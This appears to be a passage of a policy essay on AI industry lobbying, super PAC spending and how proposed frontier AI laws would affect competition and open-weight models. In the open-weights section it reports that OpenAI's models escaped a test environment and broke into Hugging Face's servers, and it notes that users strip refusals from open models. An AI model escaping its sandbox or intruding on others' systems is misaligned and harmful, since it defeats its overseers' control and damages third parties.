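Both sides then entered politics through super PACs, campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, initially the larger network, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. These were personal gifts, and Gage does not list OpenAI itself as a donor. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the network's aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing lawmakers who promoted them.

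Anthropic put $40 million into Public First Action, a nonprofit whose network supported candidates of both parties who favored binding rules. Amodei and some of the company's researchers also gave to the network's super PACs. Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, used money from AI employees, teachers' unions and Democratic donors to attack candidates they saw as friendly to the industry. In 2025, Meta had set up its own super PACs for state races and promised tens of millions of dollars.

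Groups wanting more regulation outspent their opponents in the federal elections. Gage counts $44.4 million from the pro-safety groups and $27.9 million from Leading the Future and its allies by 6 November 2026.

Leading the Future spent the most on opposing Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in New York. By mid-October it had spent $8.2 million against him, more than a quarter of its total at the time. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Bores lost the primary to Micah Lasher, who went on to endorse "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Public First paid to support Scott Wiener, who had written both California bills and was also running for Congress. Bores faced the well-funded opposition that Stigler predicted for legislators who oppose an industry, but other parts of the same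 industry were paying to elect legislators like him.

Hashim and Irwin say that OpenAI's president, Brockman, withdrew a $25 million donation in September after OpenAI employees objected. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter, and a representative of Ron Conway, another large donor, said that Conway regretted giving. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the industry's groups changed tactics before the vote because voters in both parties disliked AI.

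In November Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it had entered, in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina. Its wins were mostly in safe seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t*, explains why such wins mean little. The cryptocurrency industry's main group advertised a success rate of about 92 percent, but 74 of the candidates it backed were clear or likely favorites, all of whom won. It won 10 of the 18 competitive races.

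Four Democrats whom Public First supported won, including Wiener, but most of the Republicans it supported lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), although one of the largest AI companies had provided much of Public First's money.

Party explains nearly all of this. The three Leading the Future candidates who lost were all Republicans, in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. Public First's candidates had similar backing, but their results also depended on party. If support for regulation had been a strong advantage, its Republicans should have done better than they did. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concludes that AI did not decide people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures.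 Many of those were about data centers, which *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits with shaping several key contests. Voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local measures, and neither company-funded network had made the issue its main cause.

### The charge against Anthropic

David Sacks, then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, made the best-known accusation on 14 October 2025. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had just published an essay saying he was both optimistic about AI and afraid of it. Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He said the company was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups.

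Amodei replied a week later that Anthropic preferred a uniform federal standard and had supported SB 53 because Congress was moving slowly. The law's main duties applied only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it spared the start-ups Sacks was worried about. He also said that those start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that the company would gain nothing by harming them.

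Amodei had the stronger argument on the specific charge. Anthropic did not start the state bills. Advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047, and Anthropic came to it late and with reservations. The exemption for small companies is also in the text of SB 53. His point about customers is weaker, because the start-ups that buy Anthropic's models are mostly different from the few that might compete with the company.

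The next year, the debate shifted from disclosure to the pace of AI development. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Amodei made a similar call in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, democratic governments to help control the pace of development, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its chip export controls.

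Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the September call, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). So the heads of four leading American developers were asking for a slower race at the same time, three years after Yann LeCun accused three of them of trying to capture their regulators.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the whole frontier. The government could block a training run it judged too dangerous. A developer with a much stronger new model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei still rejects a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable," because authoritarian states might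 get ahead and because AI will do a great deal of good.

Anthropic adopted a milder version on its own. It will wait 14 days before letting a new frontier model work on its successor, and it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay (Parekh, 2026). A company would choose 14 days rather than 60 to 90 if it sincerely wanted everyone to slow down but feared losing its place by going first, or if it wanted credit for restraint without giving up much.

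The proposals "met with a chilly reception outside Anthropic" (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). Sacks, still advising the president, again called the plan regulatory capture.

His charge is more plausible this time. SB 53 required companies to publish documents, which seems unlikely to keep anyone out of the market. A government that can stop training runs could misuse that power to block an incumbent's competitor. Both kinds of rule apply to the largest companies first, but only the power to stop training could end a rival's chance of catching up.

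It is odd for a leader to want the wait, for the same reason it was odd for OpenAI's founders to suggest a limit on growth in 2023. Suppose a new generation of models takes six months and the leader is three months ahead, or half a generation. If a 75-day wait adds its full length to every generation, each one takes about eight and a half months, and a three-month lead is only about a third of a generation. The leader also has the most to gain from using its strongest model immediately.

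Slowing everyone down could still be profitable, because each model would earn money for longer before a better one replaced it. A law could slow all developers without their forming a cartel. But every leading developer would benefit, so this does not explain why Anthropic has pushed harder than the others.

### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026, between the two essays, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. The filing is useful here because securities law punishes companies that mislead investors, so exaggerating in a filing is riskier than exaggerating in an essay.

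In its IPO filing, Anthropic warns that its own stance on safety is a business risk because it could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It also lists catastrophic or existential risks to humanity from its technology, its dispute with the Pentagon, and Amodei's personal reputation (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

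This does not refute Sacks. Companies list anything that might go wrong in the risk section so that shareholders cannot later sue them for failing to disclose it, and no one would expect to read there that new rules might hurt competitors. The section does show that Anthropic's lawyers thought a backlash likely enough to mention, and they had good reason to after a year of public attacks from the White House.

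The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company must balance investors' financial interests against a public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. This legally allows its directors to support a rule that lowers profits, but does not require them to.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a writer who takes the risk of extinction seriously, is less flattering. He finds that the filing plays down the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The filing presents AI that helps to build better AI as the core of the business plan, and suggests that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. He also concludes that, apart from the evaluators, Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did.

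A month later Anthropic did slow down alone, by a few weeks. So Mowshowitz was a little too pessimistic, but he was right about the incentive. A company that believes self-improving AI will determine who wins would want a law that delays everyone, whether it was worried about safety or market share, because the law would protect it from a rival who would otherwise go first.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day the essay appeared. The rise is very weak evidence that investors saw the proposals as good for the company, or at least not as a threat, because the stock had swung sharply since it began trading eleven days earlier and Congress had passed nothing.

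### The federal bills of 2026

The first serious federal text was a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

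In July the two sponsors introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act. It would still have preempted new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, as the Foundation for American Innovation explains. The Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI group that later spent money on Republican Senate candidates, called this version a serious step forward. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support, and it no longer preempts stronger state laws.

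Two stricter bills appeared in early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, which makes it the closest thing to the license Altman described in 2023. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare all three bills in *The strongest AI bills yet* and note that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what the Trump administration is already doing.

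In 2023, the alternative to a license was no federal rule. By late 2026, officials were already deciding informally about the release of advanced models, and the White House had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Bullock dates the administration's change of position to April, when Anthropic announced a model called Mythos with unprecedented skill at cyberattacks. A company in this position might well prefer a statute to approval at an official's discretion.

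The SAFE AI Act closely resembles Amodei's essay in proposing evaluators inside companies and limits on pace. Similar ideas had been in circulation for months, so the resemblance is not evidence that Anthropic wrote the bill. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, a provision absent from Amodei's five principles. In 2024, when the choice was between liability and inspection, Anthropic asked for more reliance on liability. Whether it now accepts both will be better evidence of its position than another essay.

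Broad principles are easy to endorse because the burden they impose depends on details that come later. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made this point in its comments on a June 2026 blueprint for governing frontier AI. The effectiveness of a requirement that government test models before release depends on the agency's staff and tools, and a promise of liability for severe harms has little effect until someone turns it into a workable standard. A developer could support both and expect neither to bind it for years.

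### What the opponents stand to gain

Opponents of regulation have at least as much money at stake. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies that would grow faster without rules. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies train larger models, so limiting the pace of training would limit its market. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also disagreed with Amodei all year about China and open-source AI, as Parekh notes in a second post. Meta had released its models openly when it opposed SB 1047. Sacks came to the White House from Craft Ventures, a start-up investment firm he co-founded.

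They may still be right about capture, but the label fits them as well as it fits Anthropic. A company that persuades government not to regulate it has also bent policy to its own benefit, and any resulting harm falls on people who had no part in the decision.

The donors to Leading the Future are evidence against the simple accusation that AI incumbents back regulation to keep out start-ups. According to Gage, the network argues that regulation entrenches incumbents. One of its largest donors was Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, the best-known incumbent in the industry. If Brockman had expected strict rules to protect OpenAI from start-ups, he should have given his money to the other side. He may have believed that regulation would slow OpenAI more than anyone else, or that it was bad for the country.

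### Conviction, advantage or the lesser evil

Most of the industry behaved as if it wanted the mildest rule it could get. OpenAI, Google and Meta resisted the strict bill and asked for federal preemption. OpenAI and Meta praised disclosure laws once these were about to pass or had passed. In 2026, OpenAI's leaders again talked about control. Altman backed Amodei's September call, and in early December he and Brockman asked for standards to keep people in control of AI. By then voters wanted regulation, the administration was already reviewing models, and Democrats had won Congress. Philip Morris also became more willing to accept a strict law as the likely alternatives got worse.

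Altman may have changed his mind because AI in late 2026 can do things that his 2023 testimony treated as distant. The timing fits both conviction and self-interest. But OpenAI's record in 2024 and 2025 counts against conviction, because the company opposed or tried to soften nearly every binding proposal, including ones aimed at future models.

Anthropic's motives are the hardest to judge. It opposed the moratorium that its rivals and the White House supported, which helped provoke hostility serious enough to appear in its filing. Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. These facts are evidence that the company acts from conviction, but it has not yet endorsed a rule that would clearly burden it more than its competitors.

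Anthropic's $40 million gift to Public First was about 0.03 percent of the $131 billion it had on hand, by Mowshowitz's count. Even a small chance of a commercial advantage would justify spending that much, and so would a small chance of preventing a disaster, so the amount doesn't settle which motive Anthropic had.

Amodei's own account makes the two motives difficult to separate, because safety is both a goal and a selling point. He describes a "Race to the Top," in which Anthropic attracts talented people by being careful and other companies copy its practices to compete for them. He tells recruits to let the companies they rejected know which practice decided their choice. He concedes that the strategy works better for a leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the field he wants to slow.

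If Anthropic has sought an advantage, it has therefore more likely sought it through reputation than through a law that shuts out competitors. Lawsuits opened Philip Morris's files, which showed that its executives had cared most about the company's image, but no court has opened Anthropic's files.

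## How far AI safety rules would hold back rivals and open models

Anyone can work out from a bill's text whom it would burden, even if a company's motives for backing it stay hidden. The burden depends largely on which developers the bill covers, because those it leaves out have no direct compliance costs. Legislators have based coverage on the compute used to train a model, how much its developer spends, and how much the developer earns.

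### Which developers each rule covers

The usual compute threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of that size would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. The European Union's AI Act applies its heaviest duties for general-purpose models starting at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which would cost about $14 million.

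| Rule | Compute | Size test |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10<sup>26</sup> | Training cost of at least $100 million |
| SB 53, most duties | 10<sup>26</sup> | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| RAISE Act, as softened | 10<sup>26</sup> | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| EU AI Act, heaviest duties | 10<sup>25</sup> | None |
| FRONTIER Act, all frontier developers | 10<sup>26</sup> | None |
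| FRONTIER Act, "large" | 10<sup>26</sup> | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" | 10<sup>26</sup> | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion |

The FRONTIER figures come from the July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). All developers above its compute threshold would have to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. Large developers would also have to publish a safety plan and undergo a yearly audit. Very large ones would have to hire a licensed verification organization to assess them continuously.

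These rules cover few companies. According to the Carnegie Endowment, outside analysts thought in October 2025 that only a few models had crossed SB 53's compute threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* put the number of companies covered at five to eight. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, estimates that FRONTIER's top tier would contain roughly five. The obvious candidates are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

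California's legislators added the revenue test to SB 53 partly to spare start-ups. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee first set it at $100 million, and the final law raised it to $500 million. But the test also exempts a rich laboratory that has nothing to sell. The Canary post calls this the "Ilya loophole," after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence was worth $32 billion while saying very little about its work. FRONTIER narrows the loophole because its basic duties have no size test, but a laboratory with no revenue would still avoid the audit.

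Which developers and models a bill covers matters most for the strictest bills, because they could stop a release altogether. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as a law for frontier models but gives no compute or revenue threshold.

In October 2026, David Sacks attacked a different draft, which he said Anthropic had written and which classed any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations as frontier. He said it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A training run of that size costs $14 million, so he would be right about a law that applied to companies of any size. But Anthropic's earlier *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* exempted start-ups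 based on revenue or research spending, and a similar exemption would make the lower compute threshold matter much less.

### What happens as training gets cheaper

A fixed compute threshold covers more companies each year. If the price of computation halves every two years, the cost of a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations falls from $140 million to $35 million in four years. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explains that SB 1047's sponsors added the $100 million test to deal with this. But when prices halve, $100 million buys twice as much computation, so new models as powerful as those the law once covered fall below the dollar test.

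The amount of compute used to train a model is also becoming a worse guide to how dangerous the model is. Shortly after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, which improved by "thinking" for longer before it answered. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many of the largest models at mathematics and programming, and Ball and Ramakrishnan are almost certain that SB 1047 would not have covered it. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as training, including whether to count computation spent on generating training data or on a run that failed halfway. A developer close to the threshold could choose whichever definition kept it below.

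Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. Such companies change more slowly than their models, and legislators can follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods. But if a start-up could train a dangerous model for $10 million, the spending threshold would exempt it when the public most needed the rule.

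### When compliance costs would exclude a developer

Few people have published estimates of what complying with a frontier AI law would cost. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute used language models to estimate how much work the RAISE Act would require, based on the bill before legislators softened it. The estimates ranged from roughly 1,000 to 3,000 hours in the first year. At $200 an hour, 3,000 hours would cost $600,000. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company making high-risk AI systems would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

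Both estimates mostly cover documents and procedures. Serious testing, outside auditors and protection against theft would cost more, but nobody has a reliable figure for them. The table therefore compares the $600,000 with an assumed $10 million a year for a much more extensive program.

| Developer's yearly AI spending | Paperwork at $600,000 | Heavy program at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million (a small developer) | 12% | 200% |
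| $30 million (a start-up training at 10<sup>25</sup>) | 2% | 33% |
| $333 million (FRONTIER's "large" minimum) | 0.2% | 3% |
| $3.3 billion (FRONTIER's "very large" minimum) | 0.02% | 0.3% |

The heavy program would ruin the small developer and might well stop the start-up, but SB 53, the RAISE Act and FRONTIER don't require either to pay for it. A newcomer at the frontier would spend $140 million on one training run, not counting researchers' pay. Another $10 million for the program would add about 7 percent, which would rarely keep a company from entering.

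A fixed cost helps an incumbent only if it keeps competitors out, so paperwork alone can hardly benefit it. The argument that disclosure laws shield incumbents from competition is weak, unless legislators later extend the heavy requirements to smaller developers.

FRONTIER's penalties for most violations run up to $1 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A year of maximum fines would total $365 million, more than a company that only just qualifies as a large developer spends on AI. A company that misunderstood its duties would therefore risk far more than the cost of complying, and a start-up's investors might worry about this even if regulators rarely imposed the maximum.

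### Liability is a different burden

Liability costs a developer little until something goes wrong. It can also cost a small company less than a large one, because a company can't pay out more than it has. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance of causing $1 billion in damage. A company worth $100 billion would have an expected loss of $1 million. A company worth $50 million would go bankrupt after paying $50 million, so its expected loss would be only $50,000. Liability is therefore a poor way to protect the largest developers from start-ups.

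Compulsory insurance would remove this advantage, since an insurer would charge the small company for the whole risk. Uncertainty about what counts as reasonable care would also remove some of it. Under a duty of reasonable care, a court has to decide what a careful developer would have done, and would probably look at the practices of the largest companies. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) objects that companies selling access to closed models have set most of those practices. A developer that works differently could be liable even if it was careful.

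### Whom a waiting period favors

The power to refuse or delay approval of a model could affect competition much more than paperwork or liability. A newcomer that spends $10 million a month on staff and chips loses $60 million during a six-month review, six times the assumed cost of the heavy compliance program. An incumbent waiting for the same approval can still sell last year's model.

Whether the delay helps the leader depends on who has to wait. Suppose the leader finishes a model today and a rival finishes an equally good one 90 days later.

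| Rule | Leader releases | Rival releases | Leader's time alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | Day 0 | Day 90 | 90 days |
| Every new model waits 75 days | Day 75 | Day 165 | 90 days |
| Only a model stronger than any already released waits 75 days | Day 75 | Day 90 | 15 days |
| Officials approve the leader in 60 days and the newcomer in 180 | Day 60 | Day 270 | 210 days |

If every model must wait equally long before release, the leader's head start stays the same. If only record-breaking models must wait, the leader loses most of its head start, because the rival's model no longer breaks a record by the time it is finished and so can skip the wait. Slow case-by-case approval more than doubles the head start, because officials will usually know the leader's methods and staff better than a newcomer's. The rules for e-cigarettes were even worse for newcomers, because established products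 could stay on sale during reviews that lasted years.

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days applies to using a much stronger model to build its successor, not to releasing it, but it raises the same question of whom it would hold back. If "much stronger" means stronger than any competitor's model, the wait would mostly hold back the leader. If it means stronger than the developer's own previous model, the wait would also hold back companies that were catching up. Anthropic would probably lose under the first definition and might gain under the second, so the definition matters more than the number of days.

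The federal bills differ on what happens when officials do nothing. The MONITOR Act requires approval before release, so an understaffed agency would stop releases by falling behind. Under FRONTIER, a developer may proceed unless the Secretary of Commerce finds an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines that as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

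A first emergency order under FRONTIER would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. These limits would make it harder for an incumbent to use a friendly official against a competitor. But the two orders together could last 135 days, long enough for a developer with a 90-day lead to lose it. FRONTIER would also let officials suspend a developer's internal use of a model, which matters because developers now use their best models to build the next ones.

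The SAFE AI Act would go further by requiring government evaluators to test models before companies could use them, even internally. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months, although its emergency powers would begin almost at once. A company might find the bill easy to support if it expected to have a commanding lead by then or wanted time to prepare.

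### Why open weights are a special case

Rules against misuse usually assume that the developer can filter requests and suspend customers, which it cannot do once it has published a model's weights. Users can also remove the model's trained refusals, sometimes very easily. AI Frontiers reported that by August 2025 developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of the open Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. No company could monitor how people used all of them.

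But an open developer can write a safety report as easily as anyone else. Under FRONTIER, releasing the weights of an existing model is a "substantial modification," so the developer would first have to publish a new report on the risks. A company that investigated and reported those risks could still release the weights.

Liability is a harder problem for developers of open models. SB 1047 would have treated a person who modified someone else's model as its developer only if the changes used at least $10 million worth of compute. Cheaper changes would have left the original developer responsible, even though removing a model's safeguards costs far less than that. The original developer would have had a defense if its own model had not materially enabled the harm, but it would still have had to predict what others might do with the model.

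A duty to withdraw dangerous models amounts to a ban on open models, since nobody can recall the copies. A license that depends on preventing misuse also amounts to a ban on open models that are powerful enough. A federal bill from 2025 would have barred developers from releasing covered models, including as open source, unless they complied with a government testing program. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Whether the program amounted to a ban would depend on what officials required after the tests.

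The best case for exempting open models is about dependence as much as price. If only a few companies may offer the strongest models, everyone else has to rent them and accept the owners' terms. With open weights, a hospital can run a model without sending its patients' records to a supplier, and researchers can look for hidden faults. In the opinion piece *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) adds that billions of devices need protection from AI-assisted attacks and that not all their owners will pay $200 a month for it. Stout argues that banning open weights would give a small group of American companies "a legally protected moat."

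The best case against exempting open models is that a mistake would be permanent. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using software flaws that nobody had yet fixed. That month the Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K3, an open model roughly equal to the best publicly available models of early 2026. Open models are only a few quarters behind, so anyone might soon be able to download one with similar hacking abilities. A blanket exemption would also let a company escape its safety duties by publishing its model.

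Another lesson Stout draws from the Hugging Face incident is that closed developers should secure their own laboratories before asking for limits on others. That is a good reason to regulate closed developers, but it doesn't make open models safer. AI Frontiers argued in 2025 that the best models gave criminals only a negligible advantage. That argument became much weaker after a model broke into another company's servers by itself. AI Frontiers did accept that governments could require outside testing and a documented decision before release. The remaining dispute is about what should happen when those tests find a serious danger.

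Closed developers lose money if open models are exempt, because customers can switch to something cheaper. Without an exemption, the losers would include open developers, companies that host their models, start-ups that build on them, and customers who would pay higher prices. Meta has less to lose from restrictions on open models than it did in 2023. By August 2025 it had delayed its largest open model and suggested that it might keep its most advanced systems closed. OpenAI had released an open model weaker than its paid ones. A ban limited to open frontier models would therefore do little harm to Meta and OpenAI, and more to Chinese developers.

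### Limits on chips and copying

Export limits on advanced chips fit the economists' idea of raising rivals' costs more closely than any of the safety bills do. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would have to comply with a safety law themselves, whereas a chip limit makes computation more expensive for Chinese developers without restricting how much American developers can buy. It may even help American developers by reducing competition for scarce chips.

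Anthropic has supported limits on chip exports, which reduce Nvidia's sales. AI Frontiers reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI lobbied for export controls on frontier models. The companies that favor the chip limits also have a national-security argument that doesn't depend on their profits, since the chips have military as well as commercial uses.

Limits on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, have a narrower purpose. Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the company had distilled Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale, using restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions for distillation that amounted to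 theft.

Anthropic would gain commercially if the government stopped this copying, because each copy competes with the model it came from. But a company in any industry would have a legitimate complaint if competitors used fake accounts to take its work. Stout thinks the company selling access can detect such copying long before a regulator can, and that government protection would give it less reason to do so. A company can guard its accounts, as it reasonably should, and still ask the government to punish fraud. It would be much harder to use copying to justify sanctions on every Chinese open model, including those whose developers had copied nothing.

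Dean Ball, who wrote the 2025 proposal with Ramakrishnan and is now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has argued more broadly that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment at the frontier. Stout replies that Linux, a free operating system, did not stop investment in software, and that profits moved to services and applications. Both may be right, since total investment in software can grow while the companies training the most expensive models earn less. Ball's argument is about competition, not safety, because it would apply just as well to a perfectly safe open model.

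Neither export controls nor limits on model weights work completely. Stout cites a study of American export controls on China from 2007, which found that they reduced imports of the targeted goods at first, but that the affected Chinese firms increased their research and patenting. Model weights are much harder to control than chips. Freely published software generally falls outside US export rules, and the main sanctions law exempts informational materials. The government can punish people who sell access to a model more easily than people who download it.

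### What other regulations did to large and small firms

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018, provides some of the best measurements of how a broad technology rule affects competition. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), tracked the outside suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, that more than 27,000 websites used. A week after the law took effect, the websites were using 15 percent fewer suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent, and Google and Facebook gained relative share. The overall changes faded by the end of 2018, but the changes in advertising, which regulators watched most closely, lasted.

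In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues found a larger effect on new products. About a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared, and the number of new apps fell by half. Many apps earn almost nothing, so even a small compliance cost can make them not worth offering.

That result would apply to AI only if legislators imposed heavy duties on the thousands of people who modify open models or build small products on them. It has little bearing on companies that spend $140 million on one training run. The finding about suppliers is more relevant. Websites seem to have dropped small suppliers partly because they feared sharing the blame for a violation. A bank or hospital might likewise insist on a model that a licensed organization had verified, so a start-up could lose customers even if the law exempted it.

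Evidence from the wider economy suggests that regulation does not always favor the largest firms. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic's *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (2023) uses data on employees' occupations to estimate the share of wages that went to compliance work between 2002 and 2014. That share rose with size until a workplace had about 500 employees and then fell, so medium-sized employers carried the heaviest burden. The smallest may be exempt from many rules or face little enforcement.

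AI laws with exemptions would probably produce the same pattern. A developer that has just passed $500 million in revenue takes on most of SB 53's duties at once, while a much larger competitor spreads the compliance costs over far more sales. The mid-sized developer is also the most likely to threaten the leaders. But Trebbi and colleagues measured wages, which would not capture the months of waiting that might be the main burden of an AI license.

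### Designs that keep the duty and shrink the advantage

Legislators can avoid a sudden jump in duties by adding them in stages, as FRONTIER does. They could require testing once a model reaches a worrying level of ability, and require the most expensive audits only of companies with large revenues or budgets. The best measure of size would count spending as well as revenue and would include affiliates, so that a rich laboratory could not avoid the audits by selling nothing or by moving its work to a subsidiary.

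The thresholds also need to change over time. According to JD Supra, a California agency reviews SB 53's definitions every year and recommends changes to the legislature. FRONTIER would let officials raise its thresholds but never lower them. That protects start-ups from the gradual expansion that critics of licensing fear, but officials could not respond if someone found a way to train a dangerous model cheaply. The Canary post proposes letting officials lower the compute threshold. Congress could allow this for reporting and testing without changing the size thresholds for heavier duties.

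Public testing would remove part of the fixed cost, because the government could charge by revenue and a newcomer with few sales would pay little. FRONTIER and MONITOR instead rely on private verification organizations, which the Foundation for American Innovation defends on the grounds that specialists have more expertise and capacity than the Commerce Department. But losing one client would hurt an auditor that had only about five possible clients. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, with so few companies to test, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private market built from scratch.

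A government tester would need enough staff to keep up with every release, or it would delay them. A deadline for decisions would help only if missing it had consequences. The FDA had 180 days to decide on new tobacco products and took years. Congress could let a developer proceed when the deadline passes, which would protect newcomers but might allow the release of a dangerous model that officials hadn't had time to review. It could limit that default to models no more capable than one officials had already approved, and require a decision for anything stronger. Companies catching up would then usually have shorter waits than the leader, whose models would need the more difficult reviews.

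This shortcut would not suit open weights, because a model that is safe behind a company's filters may not be safe without them. A government could instead allow developers to publish weights after closed models of similar ability had been widely used for a set period without serious harm. Open developers would stay some months behind the frontier, and closed developers would keep an advantage for that long, but the delay would give people time to fix the software flaws that such models can find.

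If a license still left its holders with unusual profits, Congress could tax those profits, as it did with CFCs. This would be harder with AI. The CFC tax needed only a rate per pound, but officials would have to work out how much of an AI developer's profit came from its license and how much from having a better model.
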